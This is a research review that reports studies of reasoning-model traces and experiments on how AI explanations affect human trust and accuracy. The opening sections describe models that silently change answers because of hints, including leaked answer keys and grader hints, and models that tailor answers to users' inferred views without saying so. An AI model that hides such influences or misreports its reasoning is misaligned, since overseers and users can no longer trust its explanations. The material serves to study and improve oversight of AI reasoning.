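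Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a larger test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran similar hints on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and they changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate varied a lot with the kind of hint but little with the size of the model.

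| What the hint claimed | Share of switched answers with the hint acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models were least open about social pressure, which is also the kind of influence that ordinary users exert without meaning to.

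The exact percentages should be treated with caution. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure for the same model. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second method of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. Comparisons between hints or models judged by the same method are therefore more informative than any single rate.

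Many users see only the final answer and the reasons it contains, or a summary of the trace. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched traces and final answers separately for words connected with the hint. Of 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a hint, 55.4% had such words in the trace but not in the answer, 32.4% had them in both, and 11.8% had them in neither. For one OpenAI model, 93% of the traces contained them, but none of its 819 final answers did. Matching words is crude because it misses paraphrases and counts words that appear for other reasons. But the gap is so large that a user who reads only the answer will probably miss most of these influences.

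Newer models show the same weakness in a more realistic setting. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 public models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. They asked the models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave them evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it came either in the user's message or from a lookup tool the model had apparently used.

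When an answer matched the user's leanings, Gema and colleagues checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when evidence of the leanings came through a tool rather than a message, and less often when they had to infer the leanings from raw material. Each question had only two sides, so some answers may have matched by coincidence, and these rates do not measure hidden influence exactly. Telling the models to state the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the difference between messages and tools for seven models and widened it for four.

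Gema and colleagues also tested whether reading the trace helps a reader notice the tailoring. They used another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, as the reader. Given a tailored and an untailored case, it would rank them correctly about 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the trace added at most two percentage points over reading the conversation and answer alone.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

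Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model can omit a hint from its explanation without misreporting anything else. Its computation involves billions of numbers at once, so any account of it in sentences has to leave most of it out.

They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, whose reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then tested these failures in other ways. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. They also had the models answer the same question many times. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least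 once in 16 attempts, which suggests that it often left him out for brevity. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in data tags or visual marks.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that reasoning which never mentions a hint can still pass on part of the hint's effect to the answer. They count this in favour of the reasoning, because it shows that the text affects the answer. But an explanation that is faithful enough for a researcher studying the model can still be too incomplete for someone deciding whether to accept its answer. The invented claim about the Hohokam may well have helped produce the wrong answer, but a reader would still not learn that the professor had led the model to it.

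Other researchers have compared the written reasoning with the model's internal activity. Young reports that Boppana and colleagues (2026) used probes, small programs that read this activity, to find out when a model settles on an answer. Models often settled on one early and then wrote further steps that did little to determine it, although the trace read as if they were still working towards a conclusion. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) found that faithful and unfaithful traces correspond to broadly similar internal activity, with consistent differences that vary with the stage of the reasoning. These differences might one day help software flag unfaithful traces, but users cannot see them in the text.

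### Explaining a model and justifying an answer

Sarkar (2024) concludes in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that self-explanations are not explanations. On this view, a real explanation of an output draws on the process that produced it, as LIME and SHAP do. A language model asked to explain itself only runs again and produces text that resembles a justification. If it has no access to facts about its earlier computation, it can't report them. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it stands outside what it claims to explain. People may wrongly treat it as evidence of how the model produced its output. Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief with invented court cases after trying to check them by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real.

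The argument assumes that a model has no access to its earlier computation, which is not quite right for current designs. A model generates each new token using internal states it computed for the earlier text, including its own answer, so it may have access to some of the relevant information. In the hint experiments, models' explanations also mentioned a real influence much of the time, at least in reasoning written before the answer. The contrast with LIME and SHAP is also less sharp than Sarkar suggests, since Adebayo and colleagues found attribution methods whose output did not depend on the model at all. It is safer to conclude that self-explanations are sometimes faithful, but that users cannot tell when.

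Another reply is that the text may be unfaithful, but that this doesn't always matter. Ehsan and Riedl (2024) argue in *Explainable AI Reloaded* that an explanation can give people information they can act on without access to the model's workings. People explain their own decisions without describing their neurons, and others still find the explanations useful. Sarkar agrees with much of this. If an AI system writes a spreadsheet formula, the user mainly needs to know what the formula does, and an account of the network that wrote it would only confuse her. Sarkar proposes that chatbots say they can't explain their own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against the answer.

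Separating explanations of a model from justifications of its answers narrows the disagreement. An explanation of a model identifies what caused the output and is good if it is faithful. A justification gives reasons to believe the output and is good if those reasons are true and support it. An applicant contesting a refused loan needs an explanation of the model, while someone checking a calculation needs a justification. If every line of the calculation is correct, the result is correct, even if the model reached it another way.

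A justification helps only as far as the user can check it. Ehsan and Riedl describe asking ChatGPT to summarise one of their own papers. It invented author names, which they spotted at once. It also said the paper's framework had three dimensions when it had two, and the extra one was so plausible that one author almost missed it. They suggest that a system could break a hard question into smaller ones whose answers the user can check more easily. Without that help, a reader who knows nothing about temple mounds would have no reason to doubt the claim about the Hohokam.

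## What experiments with explained classifiers found, 2016 to 2021

People can get no help from a faithful explanation and can be reassured by an unfaithful one. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers ran many experiments on how people react to explanations of classifiers and other prediction models. Some measured whether explanations reduced distrust. Others measured reliance, and the most informative of these recorded separately what people did when the system was right and when it was wrong.

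### Explanations for people who distrust a system

A dispute over homework grades inspired one of the early experiments. Students in a large university class noticed that some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but were upset again when the instructor announced both the original and the corrected grades.

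Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, looked for the same pattern among 103 students in an online course. Each had written an essay and graded it, and several peers had graded it too. An algorithm combined the peers' grades, correcting for harsh, lenient and inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly varied what students saw with their final grade. One group saw only the grade and a note that it came from their peers. A second group also read a short explanation of how the algorithm corrects for bias. A third group read this explanation and saw every original grade with its correction.

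All participants then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. The average of these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, was the measure of trust.

| What learners saw | Trust when the grade was well below their own | Trust when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
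| Grade, procedure and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system much less than other learners did, unless they had read about the procedure.
Seeing the original grades as well cancelled this benefit. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures confused learners, who rated their understanding lower than those who had read only about the procedure. The figures may also have drawn attention back to the disappointing result.

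The six groups averaged only 17 people, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Kizilcec also did not check whether the grades were right, which is a bigger problem for judging whether trust was appropriate. A disappointed learner may have overrated her essay, or her peers may have underrated it, and the explanation could have reassured her in either case. The explanation also presented the algorithm as a fair way to reduce bias, which Kizilcec thinks may have been necessary for the effect. The experiment shows that an explanation can relieve distrust, but not that it relieves only mistaken distrust.

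People may also distrust a system because they think they understand human recommenders better. Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of recommendations*, studied software that predicts which jokes a person will find funny. *It's No Joke*, a summary of the research, describes a test with 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. The software picked the jokes people found funniest 61% of the time, compared with 57% for human recommenders. People were still reluctant to rely on the software, partly because they believed it was easier to understand how humans make recommendations.

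This supports the claim that opacity causes distrust, although the opacity here is partly a matter of perception, since few people could explain how their spouse guesses what will amuse them. If people distrust a recommender because it seems hard to understand, explaining it should help, and people do tend to be less averse to recommenders that come with an explanation of how they work. Greater acceptance would have been a small gain here, because the software was slightly better than friends and family. But it was still wrong 39% of the time, and being more willing to use it would not help people recognise when it was wrong.

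### A readable model and its large mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested a model simple enough for people to read. Such a model is its own explanation, so if it fails to help, the reason can't be that the explanation misrepresents the model. Across four experiments, 3,800 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) from Amazon Mechanical Turk estimated apartment prices with a model's help.

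In the first experiment, 1,250 participants saw eight features of each apartment on New York's Upper West Side, such as its size and its distance from the subway. Two models estimated prices by adding or subtracting an amount for each feature they used, including $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants had a model that used only bathrooms and size, and others had one that used all eight features. Half of each group could see the amounts (a clear model), and half saw only the final estimate (an opaque one). This made four groups, and a fifth had no model. The two models gave the same estimates for all but one of the apartments, so any differences in behaviour between the groups with models came almost entirely from how the models were presented.

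Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. For each of twelve more apartments, they guessed what the model would estimate, saw its estimate, and then gave their own.

People with the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its estimates, so they had understood it. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people with the opaque eight-feature model did in theirs, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely. Following it more would have made their own estimates more accurate, because on average people made the model's estimates worse by adjusting them.

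The last two apartments were a test of whether people could correct a large mistake by the model. The first was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People with a clear model could see those amounts on the screen, yet they corrected the estimate less than people with an opaque model. The evidence from the second, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was less consistent. People with a clear model made larger errors than people with an opaque one, but they did not stay measurably closer to the model's estimate. Everyone would have priced this apartment better without a model.

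Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, in case the New York prices had confused people. The main results were the same.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before hearing that there was a model, and then saw its estimates and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

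weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

A weight of 1 means that a participant adopted the model's estimate, and 0.5 means that she settled halfway between her own estimate and the model's. People gave about the same weight to the clear two-feature model, the opaque eight-feature model, and the opaque model when the researchers labelled it a human expert. This time, people with a clear model corrected the large mistakes about as well as people with an opaque one.

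The researchers suspected that displaying the amounts distracts people from the apartment itself, and that estimating the price first had made them look at it properly. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a red message warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with a clear model again corrected the mistakes less than people with an opaque model. With the message, both groups corrected them about equally, and estimates improved overall.

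In the first two experiments, participants wrote down a guess at the model's estimate before giving their own. People who understood the model guessed high, which may have raised their own answers. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step and the effect remained, so the guesses can't fully explain it. Too much information probably contributed. In the first two experiments, the clear model with eight features gave people the most to read, and they did worst with it at guessing the model's estimates and at pricing ordinary apartments.

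Readable models can still help people find errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments would mislead the model because they had read the amounts it used. They had expertise, time and a reason to look for flaws, whereas participants were pricing one apartment after another. The finding about mistakes also rests on only three unusual apartments across the four experiments, all with too many bathrooms.

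### Accuracy gains from a much better AI

Other experiments found that explanations helped. Lai and Tan (2019) asked crowdworkers to detect fake hotel reviews with a classifier's help. They tried showing the crowdworkers its answers, a statement of its accuracy and several kinds of explanation, and each made their decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that these crowdworkers were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the classifier's help, while the classifier was right 87.0% of the time.

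That is a large gain, but people could have made it without being able to tell the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, someone who accepted 83% of the classifier's answers at random and reversed the rest would be correct about as often as these people were.

The participants' behaviour fits this suspicion. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) looked at Lai and Tan's results separately for the classifier's right and wrong answers. Explanations and the other kinds of help had made people more willing to accept the classifier's answers, whether right or wrong. The participants did better with help because the classifier was far better than they were, and they would have done better still by accepting all its answers.

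### Confidence scores and feature explanations

Zhang and colleagues wanted to help people accept the AI's answer when it was likely to be right and use their own judgement otherwise. They tested two kinds of help, confidence scores and feature attributions. A confidence score is the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. The researchers checked that their model's scores matched how often it was right, which is not true of every model.

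Participants read eight facts about a person from 1994 census data, such as age, occupation and marital status, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Next to each fact, they saw how many in ten people with that attribute earned that much, which made up for their lack of expertise. They gave an answer, saw the AI's, and chose between the two if they differed. They gained 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. They completed 20 practice cases and then 40 real ones, split equally across five levels of AI confidence between 50% and 100%. Participants averaged 65% accuracy on their own, compared with 75% for the AI.

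The first experiment had 72 participants, half of whom saw confidence scores in the form "correct N times out of 10". Those who saw the scores switched to the AI's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemingly a little less often when it was below 60%. The others switched at about the same rate at every confidence level. The scores had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI before seeing its answer, which requires more trust.

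Although people relied on the AI more sensibly, their final answers did not become more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases where the AI was unsure were also hard for people. Participants were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, so when they rejected a doubtful answer, their own was usually no better. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so seeing the scores could improve few decisions. Knowing which answers to doubt raises accuracy only if the person knows something the AI doesn't. The researchers tried to give participants such knowledge by withholding marital status from the AI in some conditions, but this made no significant difference.

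In the second experiment, participants saw Shapley values as coloured bars instead of confidence scores. Orange bars showed how much each fact counted towards a high income, and blue bars how much it counted towards a low one. In principle, participants could also have used the bars to tell when the model was close to undecided, because orange and blue would nearly balance. They did not seem to do this. They switched at about the same rate whether the AI was confident or not, as did people who saw only its answers. Their accuracy did not rise and, if anything, fell slightly.

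People often cite this second experiment as evidence that feature explanations don't help people adjust their reliance, but only nine people saw the bars. Zhang and colleagues compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment. The groups were big enough to show that people relied on the AI less with the bars than with confidence scores, because that difference was large, but far too small to rule out a modest benefit from the bars over showing nothing.

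### Complementary performance

Many studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in these studies, the AI would have done even better alone. They collected the figures, including these four.

| Study and task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan, fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
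| Buçinca and colleagues, fat in meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, apartment prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

If accuracy were all that mattered, organisations would let the AI decide alone instead of using these combinations of person and AI. Bansal and colleagues argue that explanations should aim at complementary performance, where the person and the AI together perform better than either alone.

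A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 cases right. If they go wrong on different cases, someone who always knew which to believe would get all 100 right. The score would stay at 80 if they gave the same wrong answers on the same 20 cases.

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. When an AI is far more accurate than people, it probably gets right most of what they get right, so they have few chances to correct it. They can then do better just by accepting more of its answers. When the two are about equally accurate, people gain little or nothing by following the AI blindly, so an explanation has to help them choose between its answers and their own.

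The researchers recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks. In two of them, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews, of beers in one task and books in the other, was mostly positive or negative. In pilot studies, people had scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews, and the AI scored 84% on both. The third task was 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), each with four possible answers. People had scored 67% on these, and the AI scored 65%. Participants on the review tasks earned a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which was higher than they could get by copying the AI.

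About 100 people completed the task in each condition. One group worked alone. Everyone else saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was either words highlighted by LIME or a phrase that a researcher had picked as convincing. For the LSAT, it was a sentence or two of written argument, because no automatic method could produce reasonable ones. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, while two-sided explanations also argued for its second choice. An adaptive version was two-sided only when the AI's confidence was low.

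In all the groups with AI help, people were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score. When the AI also highlighted words that supported its answer, they were right 88% of the time. No kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the answer and confidence score did in any of the three tasks.

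On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People accepted more of its answers, both right and wrong, which suggests that explanations made them more willing to agree with the AI rather than better at telling when it was right. With an AI no more accurate than the participants, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the averages.

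On the book reviews, by contrast, people who saw explanations were about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues note that most people could judge these reviews correctly without help. Participants learned the correct answer after every review, so they may have noticed the AI making obvious mistakes and become wary of it. About 30% reported mostly ignoring it, compared with 11% on the LSAT. But people who saw only confidence scores saw the same mistakes, so wariness alone does not explain why explanations helped. The researchers did not test the 5% difference separately, and overall accuracy on the book reviews did not improve significantly. The result only hints that explanations do less harm, and may do some good, when people can easily recognise the AI's errors.

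As intended, people who saw the adaptive explanations agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence answers than people who saw one-sided explanations. But their accuracy did not rise significantly, perhaps because someone who rejects an answer still has to find the right one. Better-written explanations did not raise accuracy either. On beer reviews, people who saw adaptive explanations chosen by a researcher made no better decisions than those who saw only confidence scores, though more of them called the AI's help useful (70% compared with 57%).

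Participants' own accounts suggest one reason. Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of comments on how people had used the AI. Among those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned doing so to check the AI's reasoning. Another 9% had used the highlighting to skim the text faster. Faster reading may be a benefit, although the study did not measure it. But people who skim are less likely to notice what the highlighting leaves out.

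Everyone in the comparison groups saw confidence scores, which may already have given them much of the help an explanation could. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations are better than the AI's answer alone, but on these tasks a confidence score did as well as the more elaborate methods.

### Clinicians choosing antidepressants

Crowdworkers lack training that might help experts spot a bad explanation. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician read descriptions of 17 invented patients with depression and chose a drug for each patient. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for every patient, and clinicians scored 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

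Five of the descriptions came without advice. The other twelve came with a recommendation, supposedly from a machine-learning model. The recommendation was a best choice in eight cases and a poor one in four. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and attributed each to a different model, so that clinicians couldn't learn how reliable any one model was. Some recommendations had no explanation, and some had a nearly empty one as a placebo. Others had an explanation that listed four features of the patient's history or gave prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for people with insomnia.

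Clinicians' average score was 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it, while someone who always took the recommended drug would have scored 0.667. Good recommendations raised the average only to 0.384, a difference that could be chance, so the clinicians relied too little on good advice. Bad recommendations lowered the average to 0.299, a statistically significant drop.

| Explanation | Score with a good recommendation | Score with a bad recommendation |
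|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest (0.262) when bad recommendations came with a list of the patient's features. This was significantly below their score without advice, and Jacobs and colleagues warn that such explanations can worsen overreliance. The evidence for that warning is weaker than it looks, because the comparison is with no advice at all. Bad recommendations without an explanation also lowered scores, to 0.298, and the margins of error for the two scores overlap a good deal. The firmer conclusion is that none of the explanations clearly protected clinicians from bad advice. Prescribing rules came closest, perhaps because clinicians could compare the rules with their own knowledge, but the difference may be due to chance.

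The clinicians did not seem to notice how the advice affected their decisions. They were about as confident after bad recommendations as after good ones, and they rated them equally helpful whatever the explanation. Their familiarity with machine learning mattered more. Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not at all familiar. The more familiar clinicians also tended to make worse choices, although they felt more confident and rated the recommendations more useful.

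### Limits of these experiments

Most participants in the reliance experiments were crowdworkers who earned a few dollars and had no personal use for the apartments or beers they were asked about. Workers paid by the task have good reason to hurry. Bansal and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to experts making important decisions, and they mention a case in which explanations helped experts find a flaw. Medical experts became suspicious of a readable medical model when they saw it had learned that a history of asthma *reduces* the risk of dying from pneumonia. These experts were examining how the whole model worked, whereas participants in most of the reliance experiments saw reasons for one answer at a time. Jacobs and colleagues did recruit experts, but the patients were invented, so no one's treatment depended on the experts' choices.

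The sessions were also short. Participants spent an average of 13 minutes on the beer and book reviews, and about half an hour on the income task. A doctor who uses the same system every day for a year might learn what its explanations look like when it is wrong, or might stop reading them. These experiments can't show which is more likely.

Researchers also chose the few mistakes the AI made. An AI that is 84% accurate makes eight mistakes on 50 reviews, and one that is 65% accurate makes seven on 20 LSAT questions. Recruiting more people gives a more precise estimate of how they react to those mistakes, but doesn't show how they would react to others. The book reviews suggest that the choice of mistakes matters, since most of the errors there were easy to recognise and explanations had a different effect.

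Finally, most of the tasks had only a few possible answers. If the only options are positive and negative, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but a clinician who rejects one of 24 antidepressants still has to choose among the other 23. Most of the explanations consisted of highlighted words, bars or amounts of money, which offered few claims to check against other knowledge. Participants could not ask for more detail or challenge a reason that seemed wrong.

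## What the pooled results show

Lai and Tan found that explanations made people more accurate, while Bansal and colleagues found no gain beyond what a confidence score gave. The experiments used different tasks and AIs, so neither result alone shows whether explanations generally help. Researchers therefore pool experiments in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

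### Effect sizes and heterogeneity

The experiments measured performance in different units, such as the percentage of reviews judged correctly or the dollars of error on an apartment's price. Before averaging them, researchers convert each result into a standardised effect size, which compares the difference between two groups with how much individuals usually differ:

effect size = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

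Meta-analyses of performance with AI generally use Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. Suppose people without explanations get 70% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An effect of 0.5 would mean that people with explanations average 75%, and an effect of 0.1 that they average 71%. A randomly chosen person with explanations would score higher than one without them about 64% of the time if the effect were 0.5, and 53% of the time if it were 0.1, close to the 50% expected if explanations made no difference. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

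An average can also hide effects that differ between experiments. If explanations raised performance by 0.5 in half of the experiments and lowered it by 0.5 in the other half, the average would be zero even though they affected performance every time. Researchers call real variation in the effect heterogeneity. Results also vary by chance, so researchers use a statistic called I² to estimate the share of the variation that chance doesn't explain. An I² near 0% means the experiments could all have measured the same effect, while one near 100% means they almost certainly measured different effects.

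### Explanations and reported trust

Explanations seem to go with more trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies, mostly of systems other than generative AI, and found a correlation of about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They call this moderate in the abstract, but it is weak by their own scale. Differences in explainability would account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. If every study had compared equal-sized groups with and without explanations, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that average trust was about 0.4 standard deviations higher in the groups with explanations. The relationship was much stronger in some studies than in others (I² = 78%).

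Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, which can be a poor guide to what people do. If a study also asked participants how explainable the system was, a link between explainability and trust could arise because people find a system easier to understand when they already trust it.

A bigger problem is that the correlation doesn't distinguish warranted increases in trust from unwarranted ones. To find out whether the trust was appropriate, researchers need to know how good each system was and check whether explanations raised trust in the good ones and lowered it in the rest.

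### What explanations add to an AI's answers

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experimental studies from 27 articles in which people classified cases with an AI's help. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) drew on nine articles. Both compared how accurately people made decisions when they had an AI that gave explanations, an AI that gave none, or no AI. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each average is.

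| Performance with explained AI, compared with | Nine articles (2022) | 27 articles (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI without explanations | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

People did much better with an AI's answers and explanations than with no AI, but most of that benefit seems to come from the answers. In the example above, an effect of 0.09 would raise the average from 70% to less than 71%.

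The two analyses agree closely, but they are not independent because they include some of the same experiments. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation, while Haag put some AIs that showed confidence scores in the group without explanations. Confidence scores can themselves help people, so how they are classified could make explanations look slightly more or less useful. The newer average differs significantly from zero mainly because it is based on about 7,700 people, compared with about 1,000 for the older one.

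Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study for flaws that could distort its result, such as failing to describe how the researchers assigned people to groups, or dropping more than a tenth of the participants from the analysis. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Explanations added 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. The 0.05 could easily be chance. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significantly different from zero. By contrast, the benefit of explained AI over no AI was larger in the low-risk studies, at 0.62, than in those that raised some concerns.

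No type of explanation clearly did better than the others.

| Type of explanation | Added to AI without explanations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attributions had an average effect clearly above zero, but the differences between the three types could easily be due to chance. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include both a useful benefit and some harm. Haag suspects that the fit between explanation and task matters more than the type, though the analysis did not test this. A counterfactual may help someone who wants to know what to change about a loan application, but only slow down someone who has to sort fifty reviews.

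The effect of a new explanation in a new setting may differ from these averages. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in another study would probably fall, of −0.59 to 0.74. On that estimate, adding explanations to an AI could make its users considerably worse or considerably better. Haag's larger analysis suggests less variation. I² fell from 50% to 15% when Haag removed five extreme results out of 68, and the average hardly changed. Removing extreme results always reduces the scatter, but such a large drop suggests that most experiments found effects close to the small average and that a few unusual ones account for much of the disagreement.

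Both analyses measured accuracy over all cases, so they can't show whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A gain as small as 0.09 could come from people accepting more answers from an AI that is usually right. An average near zero can also hide a change for the worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more, largely when it was wrong, yet overall accuracy changed little.

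### Comparison with the better of the two

An AI's help can improve people's decisions and still leave them less accurate than the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They tested for complementary performance, where people and an AI together do better than either alone. People with an AI did better than people alone, by an average effect size of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

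Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to this result. This evidence is weaker than Haag's, because Haag compared groups within the same experiment, while Vaccaro and colleagues compared conditions from different experiments, which could have differed in much besides the explanations. Still, the two analyses took different approaches, and neither found that explanations helped much.

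The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered far more. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

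| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, what users already know may matter more for appropriate reliance than what the interface shows them. But part of the pattern would appear even without this skill, because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems. Someone less accurate than the AI could overrule its correct answers, while someone more accurate could ignore most of its advice and lose little accuracy.

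The results also differed by kind of task. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options. They gained 0.19 when people created something, such as text or an image, though this gain could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 effect sizes. With an I² of 97.7%, the overall average of −0.23 describes few situations well, so it is a poor basis for predicting how a particular person will do with a particular AI.

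### Learning from outcomes

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reply that these results look discouraging because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Most participants also received no outcome feedback, meaning they weren't told the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed included conditions with such feedback.

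Feedback could matter because people have to learn what an explanation indicates about whether an answer is right. Suppose a classifier of hotel reviews is often wrong when it highlights place names. Someone who sees the highlighting and then the correct answer over many reviews might notice this and start to distrust those answers. Without the correct answers, they would see only that the classifier sometimes highlights place names.

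In the preprint *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026), Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 370 effect sizes according to whether people had received explanations and feedback. The figures below compare how people performed with an AI to how the person or the AI performed alone, whichever was better. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which are similar to confidence intervals.

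| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Explanations were associated with a clear loss when people got no feedback and with a gain when they did, though the interval for the gain includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. These results are consistent with the idea that people need feedback to learn from explanations.

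The evidence that combining feedback with explanations helps is thin, however. The gain of 0.30 is based on 24 effect sizes from five papers, and none of the experiments varied whether people received feedback, so other differences between the papers may explain some of the gain. In one of the five, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. People working with the AI did better than either alone even without explanations, so some of the apparent benefit may come from that choice of cases.

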